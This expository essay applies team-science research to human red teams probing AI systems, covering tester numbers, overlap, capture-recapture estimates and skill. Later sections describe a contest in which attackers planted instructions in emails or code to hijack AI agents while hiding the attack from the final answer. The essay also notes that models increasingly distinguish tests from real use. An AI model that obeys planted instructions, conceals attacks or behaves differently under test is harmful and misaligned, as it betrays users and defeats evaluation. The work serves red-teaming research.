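# What team science predicts about the effectiveness of AI red-teaming groups

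## What an AI red team is and how its success can be measured

An AI red team is a group of people who try to make an artificial intelligence system fail so that its developer can learn of the failures and fix them. A failure is any behaviour that the developer, or the people affected, would count as harmful or unsafe, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong operation or an AI office assistant sending private files to a stranger. Team science is the branch of psychology and management research that studies why some groups perform better than others. Its researchers have spent decades studying questions that also matter to the organiser of a red team, including who should be in a group, how members should divide their work, and what makes them willing to speak up.

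Some of team science applies to AI red teams, but mostly by inference, because almost no study has varied the make-up or working method of a human red team and then counted the failures it found. Many red teams are also not teams in the psychological sense, because their members never talk to one another. Findings about who takes part have a fair chance of applying to such groups, but findings about trust and communication are unlikely to. Success is also hard to compare, because organisers can measure it in at least six ways, and which of two groups ranks higher can depend on the measure.

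### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to find weak points in classified computer systems. The job is now fairly well defined in cybersecurity, where people with hacking skills try to break into a specific system.

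AI developers borrowed the term and use it more loosely. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this leaves open who should take part, what resources they need and which flaws they should look for. They compared six well-known exercises and found no common practice on any of these points. At a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), participants from universities, government and industry generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial testing and that nobody has established best practices for it. Majumdar and colleagues want something broader, a collaborative review of a whole project from its conception. Most published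 evidence concerns the narrower activity of probing a system to make it fail, and "AI red teaming" has that meaning from here on.

A red-teaming exercise normally starts from a threat model, which describes the system, the ways it might fail and the people who might be involved. An undated guide from CSET illustrates this with a bank that hires a red team to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it is more worried that someone will persuade an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. The bank's choice of threat model determines which weaknesses the team can find.

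The work then has several steps. Someone picks an area and probes it. Someone has to recognise that an output is a failure, which is not always obvious, and record it well enough for another person to reproduce it. The organisers combine the findings, remove duplicates and rank the rest. Finally, the results have to reach someone with the power to fix the problems. A group that excels at probing can still be very poor at reporting, and different parts of team science apply to each step.

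### Who does the work

Red teams come in roughly four forms. Large developers keep in-house teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of Microsoft's team, which had by then tested more than 100 products. Developers also invite outside experts in fields such as medicine, law or national security. According to a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, these experts tend to have looser time limits than other testers and sometimes get a version of the model without safety guardrails.

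Another arrangement is to pay a crowd of red teamers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recruited crowdworkers for short sessions and later released a dataset of 38,961 of their attacks. Public contests and live events, such as the one at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, are open to a wider group. The argument for including the public is that they behave like ordinary users. *Reality Check* (2025) points to "off-label" uses, and to failures across languages and cultures, that expert red teamers may not anticipate.

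Conditions vary widely across these forms. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier exercises and reports engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, with pay ranging from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's time.

### Teams, and people who happen to share a task

The term "red team" is used for two kinds of group that psychologists distinguish: interacting teams and nominal groups. Members of an interacting team share a goal, depend on one another's work and talk while doing it. Members of a nominal group work separately, and someone combines their results afterwards. Four doctors discussing whether a chatbot's answer would hurt a patient are an interacting team. Four hundred crowdworkers who each spend half an hour alone with the same chatbot are a nominal group.

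Majumdar and colleagues' claim that red teaming is "fundamentally a team exercise" looks wrong as a description of published practice. The 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues covers 38 exercises run by people and 190 automated methods. Its appendix lists 14 of the 38 exercises as individual and 5 as team-based, and places the other 19 under neither heading. None of the 5 team-based exercises is among the 11 that it lists as asynchronous, meaning that people took part on their own schedules.

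These counts are rough. The reviewers could see only public reports, and companies publish little about their in-house teams, which are probably the most team-like. Half the exercises have no code, and at least one code is disputable. The appendix lists a medical exercise by Chang and colleagues as individual work, but *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same exercise and attributes the work to teams of clinical and technical participants. Counting it as team work would make the split 13 to 6, with individual work still well ahead among the coded exercises.

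Balazadeh and colleagues ran one of the few exercises that clearly used interacting teams. At a 2024 conference on machine learning in healthcare, they split 46 participants into 12 groups of three to five, put at least one clinician in each, and gave them about two hours with four language models. Each group asked its clinicians how they work, thought up realistic questions for a model, and judged the answers together. The groups reported 32 different prompts that had drawn a potentially harmful response, or about one for every three person-hours. It is hard to say whether this is a good rate, or whether talking together helped, because the organisers had no comparison group of clinicians working alone. Since the 12 groups worked in parallel and the organisers pooled the results, the exercise as a whole was a nominal group whose members were small teams.

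Which findings can apply depends on whether the red teamers interact. Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that one can speak up, ask questions or admit an error without being punished. It can hardly affect what a crowdworker finds if there are no colleagues to speak up to, though it may affect whether that person tells the organiser about a confusing rule. Transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of which member knows what, requires members who have met. Research on team composition applies more widely, because who takes part matters whether or not they talk to each other.

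### How team science describes a group

Most of team science rests on the input-process-output model, usually credited to the social psychologist Joseph McGrath in the 1960s. Inputs are what a group starts with, above all the number of members, their skills and their backgrounds, which together are called its composition. Process is what members do with one another, such as dividing the work, sharing information and settling disagreements. Later researchers separated out the attitudes that develop in a group as it works, such as psychological safety, which can be called climate. The output is the result. For example, a red team might consist of two nurses and a security engineer (input) who compare notes every hour (process). The nurses feel free to contradict the engineer (climate), and the team reports nine serious failures (output).

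Researchers usually express the strength of a link between two measures as either the correlation, r, or its square. The correlation runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely the two measures rise and fall together. Its square gives the share of variation they have in common. An r of 0.3 is respectable in this field, but it means the measures share only 9% of their variation. If a trait correlates at 0.3 with performance and both follow a bell curve, a team in the top half on the trait has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on performance, compared with 50% if there were no link. That difference helps an organiser who sets up hundreds of teams, but it offers little guidance to someone choosing between two candidates for one team.

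The standardised difference, often written d, compares two conditions. It is the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread within each condition:

d = (average of condition A − average of condition B) / standard deviation

A d of 0.5 means the average group in condition A does better than about 69% of the groups in condition B. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Both numbers often come from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier studies into one estimate.

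A correlation between good feeling in a team and its success does not show that the feeling caused the success, because success can produce good feeling just as easily. Many workplace studies also measure performance by a supervisor's rating. The supervisor of a sales team can see the sales, but the supervisor of a red team cannot see the failures it missed, so the rating may mostly reflect how busy and confident the team looked.

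### What sort of task red teaming is

Whether a group beats its members depends heavily on how their efforts combine. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner set out the standard classification in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). In an additive task, the contributions sum, as when people shovel snow. In a disjunctive task, the group needs one right answer, so it can do as well as its best member, provided the others recognise the answer. In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed, so the group can do only as well as its weakest member, as with climbers on one rope. Steiner added that a group's actual productivity equals its potential minus what it loses through faulty process, for instance when members wait for each other or work less hard because others are working.

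Red teaming mixes types of task, and the mix changes from step to step. The search for any single failure is disjunctive, meaning that the group has found it once one person triggers and recognizes it. The search for the whole list of failures is close to additive, except that duplicates count only once. If one tester finds six failures and another finds five, and four are the same, the pair has found seven. A new tester who looks where nobody else has looked therefore adds more to the list than an equally productive one who repeats the others' finds. A first prediction is that variety among testers should help during the search, and that talking may hurt if it leads everyone to search the same place.

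The later steps look different. Deciding whether a borderline answer is harmful takes judgement, and a group gains from discussing it only if the member who is right can persuade the rest. Getting a failure fixed resembles a conjunctive task, because one person must trigger the failure, another must confirm it and a third must act on it, and if any of them lapses, it doesn't get fixed. So whether teams do better than individuals at red teaming probably depends on the step.

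### Six ways to keep score

The simplest measure is the number of failures after removing duplicates. The count depends on what the organiser treats as a duplicate. Balazadeh and colleagues counted 32 prompts but later sorted the responses into only ten categories, such as invented facts, misread images and telling users what they seem to want to hear. One could fairly call this 32 failures or ten kinds of failure.

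Measuring severity is useful because one dangerous failure can outweigh thirty trivial ones. But someone has to grade severity, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as harm in areas such as stereotyping and hate speech.

Coverage is the share of the kinds of failure present in a system that an exercise has found at least once. It comes closest to what a developer wants to know and is the hardest to obtain, because nobody has the full list of what is present, unless someone planted the failures or estimates the unseen ones from the overlap between testers. In practice organisers substitute a list drawn up beforehand. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use six categories and define coverage as

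C = (categories with at least one detected failure) / 6

They point out that a method which finds many variants of one failure can have a high raw count and still score badly on their formula. But the formula gives a perfect score to six minor finds, one per category, and nothing for a failure outside the six categories. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues call coverage a design decision because an exercise cannot show the absence of harms that no one was asked to look for. They also found in simulations that the wording of instructions alone shifts how often attacks succeed.

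A finding is novel if the developer did not already know of the failure, and reproducible if another person can make it happen again. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated all their prompts on all four models two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that had first produced them. Developers change their models often, and the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. The result of a late check therefore depends as much on the model as on the team, so it is fairer to repeat each finding several times right away. A failure can also stay hidden throughout a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes reliable testing before release harder.

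Then there is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Published reports favour it because it is one number and looks comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how often it is not. In one published comparison a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, and the older one had a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on any one try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

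1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of tries. In their own test on one model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised method in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Similarly, if red teams report how many goals they achieved at least once, a team of ten will tend to outscore a team of two even when they are equally skilled.

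The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Suppose two red teams of equal size each make 200 attempts to find failures in a system. The organisers have planted ten kinds of failure in it, three of them severe.

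| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 80 | 20 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 10% |
| Distinct failures | 12 | 9 |
| Kinds of failure found | 3 | 7 |
| Coverage | 30% | 70% |
| Severe kinds found | 1 | 3 |
| Failures new to the developer | 1 | 4 |
| Failures that recur on a second try | 11 of 12 | 6 of 9 |

Team A found one area where the model failed easily and kept testing there. Team A leads on success rate, distinct failures and reproducibility. Team B tried many areas, and nine in ten of its attempts failed, but it found every severe kind of failure. Most developers would rather have hired Team B, though Team A would have won a contest that paid per successful attempt. Something similar happens in real exercises. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues reports that some testers under time pressure kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs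 were easy to get there.

The best available measure of a red team is probably the number of distinct, serious failures it finds that a second person can reproduce, considered together with coverage and hours spent. Attack success rate is better suited to comparing systems or attack methods under fixed conditions. No measure can settle what it means when an exercise finds nothing. As CSET's workshop report notes, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A weak team testing a flawed system may report no failures, just as a strong team testing a sound one would.

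### Three grades of evidence

Few studies have tested AI red teams directly, so most predictions about them come from other settings, and it matters how much those settings differ from AI red-teaming. The strongest grade of evidence, "measured in AI red teams", means that people probed an AI system and someone recorded what they found. Within this grade, a description is weaker evidence than a comparison. For example, the healthcare workshop shows what 12 mixed groups found in two hours, but not whether mixing them was the reason.

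The middle grade is "inferred from similar fault-finding tasks". Like AI red teamers, people who check software for bugs or websites for flaws are looking for an unknown number of defects, and they often find different ones. Results from these tasks should therefore carry over fairly well to red teaming, but less well where an AI system's answers change from one try to the next or where people dispute whether an answer is harmful.

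The weakest grade is "inferred from ordinary work teams", such as hospital wards, sales offices and student project groups. The grade reflects only how much these teams differ from a red team, and the studies behind it are often the largest and most careful of the three grades. A correlation drawn from hundreds of work teams may therefore be well established for work teams but still be a guess about people trying to break a chatbot. The difference is greatest when the red team is a nominal group and the finding depends on members talking to each other.

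## How the chance of finding a failure grows with the number of testers

Suppose a chatbot has one particular failure, and a red teamer working alone has a 10% chance of finding it. A second red teamer does not raise the chance to 20%, because sometimes both will find it. The easiest way to get the right figure is to work out the chance that everyone misses. If tester i finds the failure with probability p_i, that tester misses it with probability 1 − p_i. If the testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of these numbers (∏ means "multiply together"), so

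P(at least one tester finds it) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If n testers work independently and each has the same chance p of finding a failure, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, this chance is 19% for two testers and 41% for five.

| Chance per tester | Chance with 5 testers | Chance with 20 testers | Testers needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 7 |
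| 10% | 41% | 88% | 22 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2,302 |

Few exercises have enough testers for the bottom half of the table. If the 46 participants at the healthcare workshop had each worked alone, they would have had about a 37% chance of finding a failure that one tester in a hundred finds. The table also shows that when p is small, making each tester ten times as likely to find a failure helps about as much as recruiting ten times as many testers.

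The same arithmetic applies to attempts, as in the earlier example of 392 tries at one request. Kaur (2026) uses it in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of test prompts, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, a set of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, will show no harm about 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that, for rare harms, using probes that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones is more efficient than adding prompts.

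The formula is arithmetic and holds for any search by independent testers, but the size of p and the independence of real testers have to be measured. Nobody appears to have measured either for human AI red teamers, so the figures below come from similar fault-finding tasks.

### Why five testers are rarely enough

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 studies of user interfaces. In five of the studies, ordinary users tried a product while an experimenter noted where they got stuck. In the other six, evaluators inspected the product for breaches of established design principles. If a product has N problems and the average person finds a share λ of them, the number that i people find is

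Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

The curve fitted most of the studies very well. The average λ was 0.31, and at that value five people find 84% of the problems. This matches a popular rule of thumb in usability testing that five testers are enough.

Nielsen and Landauer thought five people suited teams with little money, or teams that redesign the product and test it again after each round. But for one thorough test of a medium-to-large product, they estimated that 15 users or 16 evaluators would be worth their cost. The average share of problems that one person finds, λ, varied widely, from 0.12 for a suite of office software to 0.58 in one review of a telephone banking system. Five people would find 47% of the problems at the lower value and 99% at the higher one. In the test of the office suite, 15 users ran into 145 problems, and 76 of those came up for only one user each, which suggests that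 more users would have found more problems.

An average λ also hides the failures that are hard to find. Imagine a system with 100 kinds of failure, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each tester has a 60% chance of finding each easy one and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. The average is 31%, as in Nielsen and Landauer's data, so their curve predicts that five testers will find 84 kinds. They would actually find about 54, including nearly all the easy ones and about five of the hard ones. Fifteen testers would find about 63, while the curve predicts almost all 100.

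In usability work this may not matter much, because severe problems tend to be easier to find than minor ones. AI systems may well be different, because before outside testers arrive, the developer has usually fixed the failures that anyone can trigger. The serious ones that remain are more likely to be hard to find.

Five testers also find a smaller share of the problems when the task is open-ended. *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test in which 18 people shopped for CDs on a music website and ran into 247 obstacles. The first five shoppers found only 35% of them, and later shoppers kept finding new ones, some of them serious, until the end. Perfetti attributes this to the shoppers all looking for different products and going about it in different ways. People can ask a chatbot about almost anything, so five testers will probably find a smaller share of a chatbot's failures than of a calendar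 program's.

The result also depends on which five people the organiser gets. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others found 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. The formula shows why small groups are risky when testers are unequal. If one tester has a 50% chance of finding a failure and four others have a 5% chance each, the group finds it 59% of the time. Replacing the strong tester with a fifth weak one lowers that to 23%. Adding testers therefore improves the average result and reduces the risk of a poor one.

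### People who see the same thing report different problems

Some of this variation arises because testers do different things with a product, but people also report different problems when they watch the same recording. Researchers call this the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators videotapes of the same four test sessions. Between them, the evaluators reported 93 problems. All four reported only 20% of these, and 46% appeared on just one evaluator's list. Agreement was better for severe problems, with all four evaluators reporting 41% of them, but 22% were still reported by only one evaluator.

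Any-two agreement, the usual measure, is the number of problems that both evaluators in a pair found divided by the number that at least one of them found, averaged over all pairs. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews 11 studies, in which agreement ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both novices and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* later collected 33 results and found a median of 27%. The lowest, 4%, came from an exercise in which four teams tested the same calendar program and listed 162 problems, only one of which appeared on all four lists. Median agreement rose to 59% when evaluators had watched the same users, so differences between sessions seem to account for much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

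Even experienced evaluators miss many of the problems that their colleagues find. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recordings of usability test sessions in groups of nine and ten. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found, and 40% to 50% of those that at least one member considered serious or critical. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% to 30% were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

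An AI red teamer likewise has to trigger a failure and then recognise it. Suppose a tester has a 20% chance of triggering a failure and a 50% chance of recognising it, so p is 10%. If a second person reads the transcript and has an independent 50% chance of spotting the failure, p rises to 15% without any new attempts. Adding a second full tester instead would raise p to 19%, but reading a transcript usually takes much less time than producing one. A second reader is therefore probably an efficient use of time, judging by similar fault-finding tasks. The gain should be largest where the harm is subtle, as with plausible but wrong medical advice, and smaller where most testers would notice the failure, as when a model prints a stranger's password.

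### New people or new programmes

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outside security researchers for reporting flaws in an organisation's software, provide evidence on a larger scale. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts them. The number of bugs found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

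The figure of 1.10 is weak evidence that doubling a red team would double its findings. It looks inconsistent with the detection formula, in which each extra tester adds less than the one before, but the formula's curve is almost straight while each person finds only a tiny share of the bugs, and large software products contain a great many. The direction of cause is also unclear, because programmes with plenty of bugs to find probably attract more researchers. The data seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing, since they consist of rewards paid.

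A few researchers found far more bugs than the rest, but even they found a limited number in any one programme. The chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose, so researchers did better by moving to another programme. Maillart and colleagues argue that each person brings particular skills and a way of thinking, and has less to contribute after using them. They advise organisations to prioritise recruiting people new to a programme over keeping those who have already done well. If the same applies to AI red teams, an organiser with money for more hours should usually spend it on new testers, unless newcomers need a long time to learn the system.

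Starting a new programme is a less reliable way to get more findings. A launch brings a burst of reports, but by the sixteenth week a programme receives roughly a third as many as in the first. Some of the burst also comes at the expense of other programmes. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme that month. A developer that opens a second red-teaming contest may similarly draw testers away from its first. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing researchers' attention to major updates within an existing programme, since new code is likely to contain new bugs. The closest equivalent in AI would be to invite testers back when the model changes.

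### Testers who miss the same things

The detection formula assumes that if one tester misses a failure, the next is no more likely to miss it. This is often wrong for testers with the same training. Suppose only people with a certain background would recognise a failure, and one potential tester in ten has that background. If an organiser picks five testers at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them has it. If all five come from the same university course, they may well all have it or all lack it, and then the chance is only 10%. The average tester is equally good in both cases, so the formula gives 41% for both groups, which is about four times too high for the classmates.

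Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a general version of this result. Let θ be the chance that a fault-finding method misses a given fault, which varies from fault to fault. If two people apply the method separately, the share of faults that both miss is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

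An organiser who assumed independence would multiply the two testers' average miss rates and get (average of θ)². The true share of failures that both testers miss is this figure plus the variance of θ, so it is larger unless every failure is equally hard to find. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard failures, each tester misses 69% on average. Independence implies that both testers miss 48% of the failures, but the true figure is 56%.

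Littlewood and colleagues also show that two different methods can do better than independence predicts when the faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In the example of the missing background, an organiser who knew that there were ten equally common backgrounds could recruit five testers from five different ones, raising the chance of including the right one to 50%.

Testers who work separately can still share blind spots. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification and told them not to discuss it. Across one million test cases, six versions never failed and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. Yet the failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, and in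 some test cases eight versions failed together. The experiment is only indirect evidence about red teaming, because the students were writing software rather than looking for faults in it, but it shows that people who don't confer can make mistakes in the same places.

AI red teamers in a nominal group have further reasons to find the same failures, since they often work from the same instructions and may have read about the same well-known attacks. It is fairly certain that the formula overstates the value of similar testers in an AI exercise, because some failures are surely harder to find than others, but the size of the error is unknown.

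### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between testers can also help an organiser estimate how many failures remain. Biologists count the fish in a lake by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have borrowed the method, treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

Suppose tester A finds 30 failures, tester B finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30 failures, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the failures in the system, then B's 20 are 40% of the total, which must be 50:

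estimated total = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Together A and B found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different failures. With an estimated total of 50, that leaves about 12 unfound. (A and B also share 12 failures, but this is a coincidence.) Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of 49. Nielsen and Landauer's version for two evaluators gives 52.

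These formulas agree because they rest on the same assumptions, so their agreement is little reassurance that the estimate is right. The estimate is also sensitive to how duplicates are defined. If the organiser decided that only ten of the failures on the two lists were the same, the estimated total would rise to 60 and the number still unfound to 20.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. In the earlier example of a system with 50 easy and 50 hard failures, two testers would find about 31 failures each, with about 18 in common, for an estimated total of 53. They would believe they had missed about nine failures when they had missed 56. A failure that neither tester could find has no effect on the estimate.

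The estimated number of failures comes out too high if the testers look for different kinds of failure. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example from outside AI testing, in which two methods extracted citations from a set of documents, one by looking for labels and the other by looking for names. Authors normally cite by one or the other, so the lists overlapped little, which inflated the estimated total. The same would happen in a red team if one member tested only for privacy failures and another only for bad medical advice. A high estimate of what remains is a good reason to keep testing if the testers looked for the same kinds of failure, but a low estimate is weak evidence of safety.

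No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for an AI red-teaming exercise with human testers. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to a related problem, incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, using synthetic data. It also cites another related use, a project called VSAT, which estimates how complete a security audit of a web application is when a language model performs it.

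*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, the chance that the next session with an AI system will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 200 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 3%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough. They tried the method on records of people working with AI coding agents. The method requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, but red teamers deliberately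 do things that ordinary users rarely do.

Capture-recapture would suit a human red team better, because it needs only two groups that test the same things separately, a record of who found what, and a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a duplicate. An organiser could add the estimate to an exercise like the healthcare workshop with little extra work, and treat the result as the minimum number of failures.

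## How much depends on the skill of individual testers

An organiser can raise the chance of finding a failure by adding testers or by choosing better ones. Choosing better ones works only if testers differ a lot in skill and the organiser can tell beforehand who is skilled. Psychologists have studied how much members' ability matters in ordinary teams. AI red-teaming contests have produced far more data, but contestants decided how long to work, so their results reflect effort as well as skill.

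### Ability in ordinary teams

Team researchers usually measure ability as general mental ability, which IQ tests try to capture. *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (Bell, 2007) combined earlier studies of how members' abilities, values and personalities relate to their team's performance. It found a correlation of 0.31 between a team's average mental ability and its performance.

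Bell also tested whether the best or the weakest member matters more. Team performance correlated at 0.34 with the ability of the lowest-scoring member and at 0.27 with that of the highest-scoring member. According to Steiner, the answer should depend on the kind of task. Bell's figures can't settle the question for red teams, because their margins of error overlap and the studies used many kinds of task. How much members differed in ability had almost no correlation with performance (0.01).

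The setting made a larger difference. Ability correlated with performance at 0.31 in laboratory studies and 0.18 in workplaces. Personality showed the opposite pattern. Conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.04 in laboratories and 0.30 in workplaces, and agreeableness at 0.03 and 0.31. Peeters and colleagues found a similar split in another meta-analysis, *Personality and team performance*, where average conscientiousness predicted results in professional teams (0.42) but not in student teams (0.00). A plausible reason is that laboratory groups often spend only an hour or so on a puzzle, so it hardly matters whether a member is reliable or pleasant, while colleagues have to rely on each other for months.

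Many AI red teams are closer to the laboratory groups in this respect. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* (Driskell, Funke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fluid teams" for near-strangers who assemble at short notice, do one task and disband. The groups at the healthcare workshop fit this description well. So ability probably matters more than personality in a short exercise, while conscientiousness probably matters more in a permanent in-house team, whose members have to write up failures and retest them after each update. This is an inference from ordinary work teams.

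Even the link with ability may be weaker than Bell's figures suggest. In *Reviewing Work Team Design Characteristics Across Industries*, Carter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 398 studies and found a correlation of only 0.07 between a team's average cognitive ability and its performance. In high-technology firms it was about zero. Bell corrected for measurement error, which raises correlations, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Another possible reason is that high-technology firms hire selectively, so the remaining differences in ability may be too small to show up in results. This effect, called restriction of range, also applies to any red team whose organiser screens applicants.

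An IQ score is also a poor measure of skill at red teaming. Someone with an average score may be much better than a brilliant chemist at making chatbots misbehave. Evidence about general ability is therefore a weak guide to whom an organiser should recruit.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Choosing skilled individuals would matter less if a group's performance depended mainly on how its members work together. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) argued for something like this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores.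 This factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the smartest member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

Other researchers have disputed both the factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several such studies and concluded that the factor explains little of the variation in performance on most tasks. They also showed that a few groups who make little effort on any task can make it look as if there is a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They detected no effect from sharing speaking turns evenly.

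Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, replied with a much larger dataset of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found the general factor again and reported that the way a group collaborated predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. But measures of how well a group collaborates on a task can overlap with how well it performs, so the comparison may favour collaboration.

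The larger dataset makes it hard to dismiss the factor altogether, but it is still unsettled how much of it comes from members' own ability. The dispute has limited relevance to red teaming because none of these studies asked groups to find faults in an AI system, and their results apply only to interacting teams.

### Why fifty people produced most of the successes

Contests provide direct evidence about AI red teamers, though mostly about individuals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with $40,000 in prizes run by the company Gray Swan AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails or code. To succeed, they usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. The 464 contestants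 made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. If the same 50 people led on both counts, the contestants divide as follows:

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,800 | about 80 |
| Successes per person | about 150 | about 2.5 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | about 3.2 | about 3.2 |

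Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The top 50 participants had sixty times as many successes per person because they made sixty times as many attempts, so the figures are better evidence of disproportionate influence than of skill.

Equal success rates don't prove equal skill either. Contestants could choose their targets, though they didn't know which model was which. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, so two equally skilled people could differ seventeenfold in their success rates by attacking different models. The most active contestants may have spent more of their time on hard targets. Skilled people may also make more attempts, since early success gives them more reason to continue.

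The attacks that worked most widely are better evidence of individual skill. Dziemian and colleagues grouped similar successful attacks and found five families that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. Each of the four families that covered the most scenarios came from a single person, and the broadest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth. This suggests that a few people can find attacks that hundreds of others miss, although someone who makes thousands of attempts also has more chances to find one.

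A single success against a hard target may be better evidence of a tester's skill than dozens against an easy one. Dziemian and colleagues tried a sample of successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus.

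The contest also showed no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it, but this is weak evidence about the value of more testers. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, too narrow a range to reveal much. The success rate is also measured per attempt, so there is no reason to expect more people to raise it. More people should find more distinct failures, but the comparison did not measure that.

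### Why success counts rise without new kinds of failure

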